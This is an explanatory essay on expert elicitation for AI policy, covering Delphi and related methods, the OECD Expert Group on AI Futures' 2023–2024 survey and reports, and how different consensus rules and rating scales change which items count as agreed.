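# Expert Elicitation on AI Futures: Agreement, Disagreement and the Effect of Framing

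## What does it mean to ask experts about the future of AI?

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgements from knowledgeable people on a question that data alone cannot answer. Environmental agencies, climate scientists and food-safety regulators use it. Researchers and governments now also use it to ask when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach certain abilities, how they will affect jobs or security, and which policies deserve attention. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies, consulted its Expert Group on AI Futures in this way.

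Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy scholar, writes in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that elicitation seeks "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", often as probability distributions. For example, an economist forecasting growth in 2030 might give a low figure she is 90% sure growth will exceed, a middle figure, and a high figure she is 90% sure growth will stay below.

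Expert elicitation takes much more preparation than calling a few professors. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lists steps common to all the methods it covers. The organisers define the question, choose people with the right expertise and decide how to express probabilities. They review the evidence, run the session in a way that counters known biases such as overconfidence, and keep a record.

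### Why ask people at all?

Norman Dalkey, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thought that policy analysts handled well-confirmed facts with great care but left everything else to "judgment" or "wisdom", terms that nobody explained. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) sorted the inputs to a decision by how much evidence supports them. He used "opinion" for the broad range between knowledge, which has a lot of evidence, and speculation, which has almost none. An opinion has some basis but also a real chance of being wrong. Elicitation is a set of tools for working with opinion in this sense.

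*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects economists' published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). Daron Acemoglu's estimate is about 0.07 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's range runs up to 1.3, more than eighteen times as much. These careful calculations differ largely because the economists made different assumptions about which tasks AI can profitably take over and how fast firms will adopt it. We cannot yet tell from past data which assumptions are right.

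Morgan would use elicitation only when a decision cannot wait and the best available research still leaves too little knowledge to make it, not as a cheap replacement for research.

One reason to ask many experts is that nobody knows in advance who the best one is. Dalkey also gave an argument for using the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If the true value lies above the median, the half of the group who guessed below the median are further from the truth than the median is. The same holds in the other direction, so the median always does at least as well as half the group. Dalkey admitted that this is a weak guarantee, because a group also pools its members' misinformation, and if they all make the same mistake, the median will reflect it.

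### The main methods

The simplest method is the one-off survey, in which researchers send many people the same questionnaire and report how the answers are distributed. In the largest AI example that Karger and colleagues cite, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. Avin (2024) points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that such a survey shows what people think but not why, and he would treat the result as data about current beliefs, not as a calibrated prediction.

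A Delphi study aims to learn more from a group than a single round of questions would reveal, without bringing its members together in a room. The method began at RAND in the early 1950s. In 1953, Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer added its key feature, repeated questioning with controlled feedback. An early exercise dealt with bombing strategy from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner. They published their account a decade later. Dalkey found the name, a reference to the Greek oracle, rather misleading because there was little oracular about the procedure.

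Khodyakov (2023) lists four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to the participants, and a statistical summary of the group's response. Dalkey (1967) explained in *Delphi* that the person who talks most in a committee tends to sway it, whether or not that person knows most. Anonymity removes that advantage. Controlled feedback filters out the irrelevant talk that fills meetings. Because a statistic represents the group's response, nobody has to give in just to produce a common text.

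In a typical exercise, the organisers first ask for numbers, such as the year a technology will arrive. They send back the median and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers) and invite everyone to revise. People whose answers still lie far from the median then give their reasons, which the organisers summarise and circulate without names. Others reply with counter-arguments, and the group estimates again. The exercise produces a final set of estimates, a measure of their spread, and the reasons behind the outlying ones.

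People often describe Delphi as a machine for producing consensus, and its inventors encouraged them. Dalkey and Helmer, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Yet by 1967 Dalkey was writing that the method makes no particular attempt at unanimity and that a spread of opinion in the last round is the normal outcome. So a Delphi study that ends in disagreement has not failed. (Whether a narrow spread counts as consensus depends on a numerical rule, which the organisers have to choose.)

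In RAND's 1968 experiments on the Delphi method, face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback tended to improve them. But the participants were university students answering questions from almanacs, so the results may not apply to specialists forecasting an unprecedented technology. In *Delphi Assessment*, a hostile review also published by RAND, Sackman (1974) advised against using the method at all until experiments had firmly established its principles.

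That advice was largely ignored, and the label "Delphi" has since come to cover a range of methods. In *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a study supported by the British government, Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026) interviewed 22 AI specialists, drew up a list of issues from the interviews and then sent the experts a questionnaire. They call this a Delphi study, but they describe no further round in which the experts could see the group's ratings and revise their own, so readers need to check what the organisers of any "Delphi" study did.

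The Policy Delphi keeps the anonymity and the rounds but does not aim for agreement. Murray Turoff described it in a chapter of *The Delphi Method Techniques and Applications*, the handbook he edited with Harold Linstone. *The Delphi Technique* explains that the organisers of a Policy Delphi look for the strongest opposing views on a policy. The result is a list of rival positions and the case for each, which a decision-maker may find more useful than a middle figure that nobody would defend.

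A repeated panel puts questions to largely the same people over a long period, producing a record of opinion over time. Because the membership is mostly stable, a shift in the median is more likely to mean that people changed their minds, and less likely to mean that different people answered. The main panel for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public, planned to run for three years. The record builds slowly. LEAP first returned to an earlier question in its eighth wave, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

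In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities for events that will clearly happen or not happen by a set date, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. A tournament therefore produces a track record for each forecaster as well as the forecasts themselves. The term "superforecaster" comes from research on one such contest, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Most people who hold the title finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one of the contest's years. They are generalists, and few of them build AI systems.

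In a scenario exercise, the organisers describe a coherent possible future and ask participants what they would do in it, sometimes in assigned roles such as a minister or the head of an AI company. Participants don't have to believe that the scenario is likely. Avin values these exercises because they widen the range of futures that people consider and give them a shared language for discussing which to aim for. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare them with defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on its probability. The exercises produce a set of possible responses and some knowledge of where those responses fail. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined artificial general intelligence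 (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) and with how much time they thought they had.

### Four kinds of question

Any of these methods can carry quite different kinds of question, and a single questionnaire often mixes them.

Some questions are about what will happen. In LEAP's ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Organisers can score these forecasts against events if they have defined "major government" and "restriction". But there is no clear test for "reaching artificial general intelligence", so forecasting platforms substitute something narrower that they can check. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the forecast dates earlier, because a narrower milestone is easier to reach.

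Others ask what would happen if a government adopted a policy. Karger and colleagues had their respondents estimate how each of six policies would change economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force. Officials need this kind of answer most. Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20% chance of some event, on its own, does little to show whether a given decision would raise or lower that chance. But estimates of a policy's effect can't be scored directly, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without the policy.

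Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing comparison indirectly. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive did so for an American programme that helps workers displaced by foreign trade. They compared workers on either side of a cut-off and found that the programme shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average. But this required a new study with its own assumptions, and the result came years after the decision.

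A third kind of question is about what matters most. Clemence and colleagues asked their specialists how urgently each issue needed a policy response and, in the same survey, how likely certain developments were over the next ten years. An expert might rate a problem as urgent because it is almost certain to occur, or because it would be terrible if it did, even though that is unlikely. Another might give a serious problem a low rating because it seems likely to sort itself out. An urgency rating combines a forecast, an estimate of harm and a view about whose harm counts, and later events can't show how much each contributed.

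Finally, experts can be asked what should be done. When Karger and colleagues asked which policies people supported, 71.8% of the economists favoured retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% favoured a universal basic income and only 13.7% favoured a job guarantee. The general public supported broad measures of this sort as well as targeted ones. An economist's training is relevant to estimating what a job guarantee would cost, but it does not settle how much a secure job is worth.

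Dalkey noted early on that, in the prevailing opinion, there is no clear sense in which value judgements are true or accurate. He proposed some substitute tests: answers should not be scattered at random or split into two opposed groups, they should converge after feedback, and two similar panels should reach similar judgements. Passing these tests shows that a panel's judgements are stable, but they could still be wrong, if value judgements can be wrong at all. A panel divided by a real conflict of values would also fail the first test, even though its members had good reasons to disagree.

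### The same average with two meanings

Suppose two experts each give a 50% chance that some AI system will cause a major accident by 2035, while in another pair one expert says 5% and the other says 95%. Both pairs average 50%, but the first two experts are equally unsure, while the second two are nearly certain of opposite outcomes.

A little arithmetic makes the difference exact. Count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who gives it probability *p* then has a variance, a standard measure of uncertainty, of *p*(1 − *p*). For a group, total variance is the average of these individual variances plus the variance between the experts' probabilities:

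| | Average forecast | Uncertainty within each expert | Disagreement between experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5% and 95% | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

The two pairs have the same average forecast and the same total variance, but disagreement accounts for none of the variance in the first pair and 81% of it in the second. Whatever happens, both members of the first pair will get a Brier score of 0.25, so the outcome won't show who was the better judge. In the second pair, one member will score 0.0025 and the other 0.9025.

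With the first pair, it makes sense for a decision-maker to hedge or pay for more evidence. With the second, it makes sense to ask both experts why they answered as they did. They may have read the question differently, or one may know something the other does not, and averaging their answers would discard that information. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a paper on river rehabilitation, argues more generally that large differences can reflect distinct schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to work out what follows from each view than to combine them.

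Real panels show milder versions of the second pair. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Anyone who saw only the median would have thought the experts were moderately confident.

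To tell individual doubt from disagreement, organisers have to ask each person for a range as well as a best guess. When Dalkey combined students' full ranges in 1968, the resulting distributions were on average three times as wide as the spread of their best guesses, so the best guesses alone did not show most of the doubt. Karger and colleagues did the same with economists, who forecast American growth up to 2030 assuming that AI advances rapidly. The typical economist's own range ran from 1.2% to 5.5% a year. Pooling all the economists' distributions, which adds their disagreement to their individual doubt, raised the top of the range to 6.4% and left the bottom unchanged, so most of the pooled range's width came from individual doubt.

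## How did the OECD's expert group look for agreement?

The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures first met on 13 July 2023. Its 54 members came from at least 21 countries, and about a third were women. The three co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. The participants named in the OECD summary of the first meeting came from quite different kinds of organisation, including the companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the digital-rights organisation Access Now, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

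The group has no decision-making power. It belongs to an informal network that advises the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, which is made up of government delegates, and a secretariat of OECD staff organises its work. According to the OECD's concept note, the group was to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Split equally among 54 people, each meeting would give each person 100 seconds to speak, so the staff could not have learned what the whole group thought from discussion alone.

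The meetings ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the published summaries normally leave out speakers' names. This protects people such as a company employee who disagrees with her employer's position. It doesn't address Dalkey's worry that the most talkative members sway a committee, because everyone in the room still knows who is speaking.

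At the first meeting, members agreed that the group should recognise and respect diverging views and not force a consensus. They wanted this to apply to the group's publications as well as its discussions. According to the secretariat, they worried that novel ideas would suffer for the sake of a "moderate unified consensus".

The group's members already disagreed on several questions. Some favoured open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, because it stops a few companies from controlling the technology. Others feared misuse and accidents if powerful models circulated without enough controls. Some wanted the group to draft policy recommendations, while others wanted to settle the underlying values first. Members also differed on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a real prospect and how much attention it deserved. Yet the concept note refers to a "broad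 consensus among experts" that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI. People who disagree about how likely AGI is can still agree to prepare for it. One member wanted to narrow the differences over the likelihood of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), arguing that this would make effective policy possible.

### The survey

At the same meeting, the secretariat told members about a possible questionnaire to help the group choose what to work on and to inform the OECD's own research. Staff drew up a list of items from research and earlier events, which members commented on and added to in their own time. The final list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. From August 2023, members rated each item from 0 to 10, once for importance and once for actionability. This made 262 ratings per person, and some members complained about the length.

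The OECD summary of the group's second meeting, held in September 2023, gives the guidance that respondents received for the two scales:

| Score | Importance: how much should governments focus on this? | Actionability: how much could like-minded countries achieve? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In no way important | No meaningful way to act, even collectively |
| 2 | Marginal | |
| 4 | Somewhat important | |
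| 5 | | Some influence, but success may be partial, uncertain or unusually demanding |
| 6 | Important, but not among the most important | |
| 8 | Among the most important issues | |
| 10 | The most important issue | Near certainty of almost complete success, through their actions alone |

The importance scale combines the size of an impact with its probability, so two people can give the same score for different reasons, as with the urgency ratings that Clemence and colleagues collected. The top score is for the most important issue, so someone who takes the wording literally will give only one 10, while someone who reads it loosely may give twenty 10s. Some of the spread in the answers could therefore come from how people read the scale rather than from disagreement about AI.

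When rating actionability, respondents had to assume that political will exists and to think about the next 10 to 20 years. A high score therefore means that a policy would probably work if governments wanted it, but it is little evidence that they will want it, which is the harder part for many AI policies.

The staff then plotted the items on a graph with four quadrants and later renamed three of them. They first called items that scored high on both scales "low-hanging fruit" and later "policy opportunities". Important items that looked hard to act on went from "dedicated attention needed" to "heightened attention needed". Items that were easy to act on but not very important stayed "nice to haves". Items that scored low on both went from "not worth it" to "not high priority". Members had asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability meant difficulty, not low priority.

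From the start, the staff also calculated a variance for each item to measure disagreement among the members. They suggested that the items with the highest variance might be the best to debate, and warned that an item's place in a quadrant could hide a wide spread of answers. The meeting summary refers to "consensus", but "convergence" is the safer word because the summary gives no cut-off below which an item would count as agreed.

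Members saw early results at the September meeting. Other members sent in their answers afterwards, and the secretariat left the specific results out of its summary because they had since changed. Unlike in a Delphi study, some respondents may have seen their colleagues' ratings at the meeting before giving their own and others only after answering, and the summary describes no second round.

### From scores to futures

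Hamish Hobbs, an adviser to the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, used the early results to sketch desirable and undesirable futures. He drew on the items in the top 20% for importance that also fell in the top half of the actionability scale. If the 20% cut applied to all 131 items, about 26 could pass it. He condensed them into six themes on each side. Most of them pair up:

| Desirable futures | Undesirable futures |
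|---|---|
| Controlled training and deployment of high-risk models | No governance of high-risk models |
| Strong technical tools for safe and ethical AI | A lack of such tools |
| International cooperation on safe and ethical AI | A race to the bottom between countries |
| Widely shared benefits | Benefits for a select few |
| Controls against excessive concentration of power | AI concentrates power in harmful ways |
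| An empowered public with democratic oversight | Frequent misuse by malicious actors |

(The two themes in the last row are simply the ones left over.)

This filter selects items with high scores, even if the experts' ratings vary widely. Suppose an item's score is its average rating, and ten experts give an item an average importance of 8. The variance is 0 if all ten rated it 8, but 16 if eight rated it 10 and two rated it 0. The item would pass in both cases, although in the second a fifth of the experts think the issue does not matter at all.

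A high average puts some limit on disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, an item with average *m* can have a variance of at most *m*(10 − *m*). This limit is 25 for an average of 5, 16 for an average of 8 and 9 for an average of 9. Items with the most extreme splits therefore can't reach the top of the list, but items with quite serious splits can.

The actionability cut removed items that members thought important but hard to do much about, so the futures left out some of the problems that may have worried them most. The wording of the themes also made them easy to accept. Hardly anyone favours "excess" concentration of power or AI that concentrates power in "harmful" ways, but people can differ a great deal over how much is excessive.

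### The September 2023 discussion

The group held its second meeting twice, on 18 and 20 September, to suit different time zones. The list of participants has 37 names, including five OECD staff or advisers. People from IBM and Intel attended, but the list does not include the staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft who were on the July list. They may still have filled in the survey. The list may also be incomplete, since one of the OECD officials who gave a presentation is missing from it. Still, some of the companies building the most advanced models seem to have been absent when the group discussed how to control dangerous models.

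The secretariat recorded the remarks about agreement in one paragraph, headed "Explore origins of consensus". Several experts were pleased to see where consensus had emerged. They advised keeping it at a high level for now and not going into the specifics of AI's impacts, which tend to be more divisive. As an example of consensus, the secretariat wrote that the survey results converged particularly on controlling dangerous models while also mitigating concentrations of power. It added that experts "seemed to agree" that a full ban on advanced AI would be detrimental, while more controlled release might be beneficial. The paragraph ends with a call for further and constant research on the items with high consensus.

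These statements rest on different kinds of evidence. The advice to stay general came from "several" people, which could mean three or ten. The convergence on dangerous models and concentrated power comes from the survey, but the summary doesn't give those items' scores or variances. Both themes had also been on the list of futures that members were asked to react to, and items got onto that list by scoring high. The view about a ban is the secretariat's impression of a conversation. There was no vote, and members who disagreed may have kept quiet. Because the remarks are unattributed, readers can't tell whether the people who welcomed the consensus also opposed a ban.

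The account may still be accurate. The secretariat deals with both industry and its critics, so it has good reason to describe a meeting fairly, and members could review draft summaries. But the account is evidence of how a group of officials understood a discussion, not a measurement of 54 experts' views.

The remarks about a ban are also high-level statements, which leave open who must do what, when and by what means. "More controlled release" might mean that a company tests a model before selling access to it, or that a government can stop the sale. A member from a company and a member from a campaign group could both accept the phrase but disagree about the details of a law that put it into practice.

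Once the discussion became more specific, members did begin to differ. One expert objected to comparing AI with nuclear technology, since AI becomes part of the fabric of society and its harms are invisible. Others answered that radiation is invisible too, and that the group should spell out where the comparison holds. One wanted to look beyond AI law, because data-protection rules might be the best way to deal with some of the harms. Another thought that governments first needed the capacity to regulate AI itself, by which he or she meant:

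- technical skills, budgets and authority
- the legal power to impose penalties
- enough international cooperation to stop activity from simply moving elsewhere
- political support in communities around the world

Two experts had a similar exchange about priorities. One wanted to put debates about governing AI's broad effects on society ahead of narrower questions of AI safety, partly because countries in the Global South have very different needs. The other agreed that governance was the final goal but saw safety work as a necessary step towards it. They shared an aim and differed over the order of work, so they disagreed less than the heading "areas of divergence" suggests.

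Members advised keeping the consensus general, but at the same meeting they also asked the OECD to look more closely at their disagreements. They suggested repeating the survey later to see whether people had changed their minds, or holding discussions to find out why particular items had high variance. A third option was to follow the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they all accept a description of it as fair. This lets people agree on what they disagree about without having to give up their positions. The secretariat promised to send members drafts of future publications so that they could check that any debates were described fairly.

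Some members doubted the scores because people favour what they already know. They said "AI safety" is an easy idea to grasp, which might explain why some of the answers about it were stronger and why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. If so, part of the agreement came from shared familiarity. Others noted that little of the survey dealt with the speed of AI progress, although governments have more time to respond to a gradual change than to a sudden one with the same final impact.

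One expert questioned the search for general agreement altogether, arguing that in a democracy AI needs to satisfy only a majority. Compromises between the extremes take too long, this person said, so governments should go ahead once there is a general level of agreement and deal with the remaining people's needs afterwards. The secretariat listed this among "other insights", as one person's view.

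### From the scenario exercise to the 2024 report

The next step was an exercise on 9 November 2023 (date from the OECD's *AI Futures* page). The secretariat had planned to develop the futures into full scenarios, then have the experts identify policies that would make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Members had asked for scenarios that took account of countries' different levels of industrialisation and political systems, since the same development could have quite different effects in each. They also wanted the likelihood of the risks occurring to vary between scenarios.

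This meeting was more public than the first two. The OECD list of the group's meetings describes its summary as "attributional" and points to a recording, so outsiders can see who held which view, though people may speak more cautiously on the record. According to the OECD (2025) summary of the expert group's sixth meeting, the scenarios later became a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group about the future of global AI governance.

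In June 2024, one member who was dissatisfied with dramatic scenarios suggested "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities advance a lot and other things stay the same. For example, language models might become far more capable but still make up facts. Such scenarios would make it easier to trace an effect to a particular change.

Some of the survey's results appeared in the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of its *Digital Economy Outlook*. Members agreed on five solutions as the most important:

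- liability rules for harms caused by AI
- a requirement that AI systems disclose that they are AI when they deal with people
- research on evaluating AI systems and preventing accidents and misuse
- "red lines", such as bans on certain uses or outputs
- controlled training and deployment of high-risk models

There was "less widespread agreement" on moratoriums or bans on advanced AI, and on international declarations about the risks of AGI. This suggests that at least some members rated moratoriums or bans highly, which doesn't quite match the September summary, in which experts seemed to agree that a full ban would be detrimental. But a member could reject a full ban and still support a moratorium, because a moratorium is temporary.

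Respondents were also sharply divided on the loss of human control over AI systems, which some rated among the most important risks and others among the least important. If half of them gave it 9 and the other half gave it 1, the average would be 5, a score nobody chose, and the variance would be 16. A ranking by average importance would place such an item well below the top, even though half the group considered it one of the most important risks. The same respondents agreed more about the absence of robust methods for aligning AI with human values, a gap that could lead to loss of control, and ranked it among the most important risks.

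By June 2024 the group had grown to more than 65 members. At its fifth meeting, Rossi reported that it had identified 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The total had fallen from 131 the year before to 125, with five fewer risks and one fewer policy option. The OECD summary of the meeting gives no reason for the change. The staff may have merged some items that overlapped, since late survey answers alone would have changed the scores but not the number of items. Rossi also presented a draft report on the ten most important items of each kind. Members could comment on the draft before it was reviewed by the Working Party on AI Governance, the government body that the group advises.

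The final version, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), came out on 14 November 2024, the day of the group's sixth meeting. The OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, a blog post about the report, lists all thirty priorities. In shortened form they are as follows (each column is a separate list):

| Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
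|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific progress | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Restrictions or bans on harmful uses |
| Less poverty and inequality | Races between companies and countries | Disclosure of key information |
| Help with global problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
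| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Less dangerous competition |
| Better information | Disasters in critical systems | Investment in AI safety research |
| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparing workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | A stronger civil society |
| Empowered citizens | Opaque systems and unclear accountability | Limits on concentration of power |
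| Accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

Inequality is on both the list of benefits, because AI might reduce it, and the list of risks, because AI might make it worse. Experts can therefore agree that a topic is important while expecting opposite outcomes.

Concentration of power, one of the two themes singled out in September 2023, appears in both the list of risks and the list of policy priorities. The other theme, controlled training and deployment, was among the five solutions on which members had agreed, but none of the ten policy headings mentions it. The nearest are the restrictions on harmful uses and the risk-management rules. The meaning of disclosure also changed. In the chapter, an AI system must reveal that it is an AI, whereas the blog post calls for developers to reveal how they built and tested their models, a much heavier requirement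 for a company.

The ten risks include a heading for misaligned objectives but none for loss of control, the item that split the respondents. One would expect this if the staff ranked the items by average importance. In June 2024, however, Rossi named the debate about loss of control as a disagreement that the group might examine for policymakers. The group then turned in its second year to subjects such as AI agents (OECD, 2025).

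The report is the OECD's synthesis, not a resolution that the experts adopted. Its abstract describes it as "informed by insights from the Expert Group" and says it also draws on research. The abstract, the blog post and the chapter do not give the number of members who answered the survey or the variance of any item. For a separate survey about risk thresholds, the organisers did report the number of participants (166). The number matters because a few ratings can shift an average in a group of this size. If two people changed their rating from 10 to 0, an item's average would fall by 1 point with 20 respondents and by 0.4 with 50.

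## How is agreement measured, and when does it count as consensus?

The OECD did not publish a cut-off for how much an item's answers could vary and still count as agreement. To set one, organisers have to decide how to measure how far apart answers are and how large a gap to allow. Researchers have made both choices in many ways, and the same answers can count as consensus under one rule and disagreement under another.

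### Measuring the centre and the spread

The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by their number. The median is the middle rating, or the average of the two middle ones if there is an even number of ratings. Both describe the centre of the answers but not how far apart they are.

Variance does. For *n* ratings *x* with mean *m*:

variance = Σ(*x* − *m*)² / *n*

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Some software divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which gives a slightly larger figure. Because the distances are squared, a rating four points from the mean adds sixteen times as much as a rating one point away. The interquartile range is the upper quartile minus the lower one, so it measures only the spread of the middle half of the answers.

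Percentage agreement is the share of ratings that fall within a range, such as "8 or above". Researchers have to choose both the range and whose answers to count.

Suppose ten experts rate the importance of two items from 0 to 10:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 3, 3, 4, and seven 10s |
| Mean | 8 | 8 |
| Share at 8 or above | 70% | 70% |
| Median | 8 | 10 |
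| Variance | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Interquartile range | 2 | 6 |

For item A, six experts are one point from the mean and four are exactly on it, so the variance is 6/10, or 0.6. For item B, the two 3s add 25 each to the sum of squared distances from the mean, the 4 adds 16 and the seven 10s add 4 each, so the variance is 94/10, or 9.4. The highest possible variance with a mean of 8 is 16, so item B's variance is more than half that of the most extreme split.

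An official who saw only the means, or only the shares at 8 or above, would think that the experts agreed equally about both items. The median would mislead her further, because it makes item B look like the stronger priority. Some common kinds of rule have the same problem:

| Rule | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median of at least 8 | Passes | Passes |
| At least 70% at 8 or above | Passes | Passes |
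| At least 80% at 8 or above | Fails | Fails |
| At least 80% at 7 or above | Passes | Fails |
| Interquartile range of 2 or less | Passes | Fails |
| At least 70% at 7 or above, and under 15% at 3 or below | Passes | Fails |
| At least 90% within one point of the median | Passes | Fails |

The rule that limits low ratings comes from *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set*, a plan for a medical Delphi study on pelvic girdle pain that applies the rule to ratings on a nine-point scale. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* similarly requires more than 80% of experts to agree and fewer than 10% to disagree strongly, so that a majority isn't counted as consensus when there is substantial opposition.

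These rules can also miss disagreement. If eight experts rate an item 10 and two rate it 0, the interquartile range is zero, because both 0s lie outside the middle half of the ratings. If the three low ratings for item B had all been 4s, the item would have passed the rule from the pelvic pain study, because nobody would have rated it 3 or below.

*Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* describes a case very like item B. The researchers had publicly registered a rule that survey questions needed a median rating of at least 6 on a nine-point scale and an interquartile range of 2 or less. One question had a median of 8, and 70% of the experts strongly supported it, but its interquartile range was 4. The researchers included it anyway because it covered something the other questions missed. Readers can see that this was an exception because the rule had been registered.

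### Two rules from studies of AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The experts used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each AI risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. The researchers counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They thought requiring 90% of experts to choose the same point would be too strict, but they didn't want to count an even split across three points as consensus.

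The paper gives the share of experts who must be exactly on the median as more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in a supplement. The charts mark consensus using the 90% condition alone. If 30% of experts answered 3, 40% answered 4 and 30% answered 5, the charts would mark consensus, although the 40% on the median is too low for the full rule under either figure.

The full rule also makes consensus easier to reach at the ends of the scale. If the median is 5, the highest possible answer, more than half of the experts must have chosen 5, so they always meet a 50% condition and nearly meet a 60% one. The 90% condition makes consensus harder to reach there, because "within one point" covers only two of the five possible answers around a median of 5, compared with three around a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median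 of 5, compared with 14% of those in the middle of the scale. We can't tell how much of that gap comes from the experts without knowing which version of the rule produced the count.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a looser rule in their 2024 Policy Delphi with 29 European specialists. For each five-point item, they found the two neighbouring answers with the largest combined share. They called 80% high consensus, 70% medium and 60% low. Both rules can be applied to the answers they published:

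| Statement | Share giving each answer, from 1 to 5 (%) | Largest neighbouring pair | Within one point of median | On the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 0, 0, 18, 45, 36 | 81% (high) | All | 45% |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models | 5, 41, 41, 9, 5 | 82% (high) | 91% | 41% |
| Resources for enforcement are important | 0, 6, 11, 17, 67 | 84% (high) | 84% | 67% |
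| The EU should regulate chips and computing power | 5, 16, 21, 37, 21 | 58% (none) | 79% | 37% |

Three of these items have high consensus under the European rule, and none passes the full MIT and Queensland rule. All four have an interquartile range of 1, so a rule that allowed a range of up to 1 would pass every one of them. (This compares the rules, not the panels, because the European experts did not see detailed results from the first round before answering the second.)

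The "high consensus" on restricting larger models combines 41% who thought restrictions unlikely with 41% who gave the neutral answer. It therefore shows that few experts expected severe restrictions, but not that most thought them unlikely. In a panel this small, one person can also change an item's rating. Eleven of 19 respondents chose one of the top two answers on regulating chips. A twelfth would have raised the share to 63% and changed the rating from "none" to "low consensus".

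### Scale length and "don't know"

For Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, 87 patients waiting for knee replacements rated the same 19 treatment goals on three scales. The number of goals that reached consensus in the first survey depended on both the scale and the share of patients required:

| Share required | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
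|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

The same patients rated the same goals on every scale. The five-point scale produced the least consensus, partly because only its top answer, "very important", counted towards consensus, whereas 7, 8 and 9 all counted on the nine-point scale.

The pelvic pain researchers found the opposite when they gave some participants a five-point version of their survey and others a nine-point version. According to *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, 24 outcomes made the preliminary list with the five-point version and only 11 with the nine-point. This time the planned rule counted the top two of five answers (40% of the scale) or the top three of nine (33%) as agreement. A longer scale therefore does not reliably produce more or less consensus. The result depends largely on what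 share of the scale counts as agreement.

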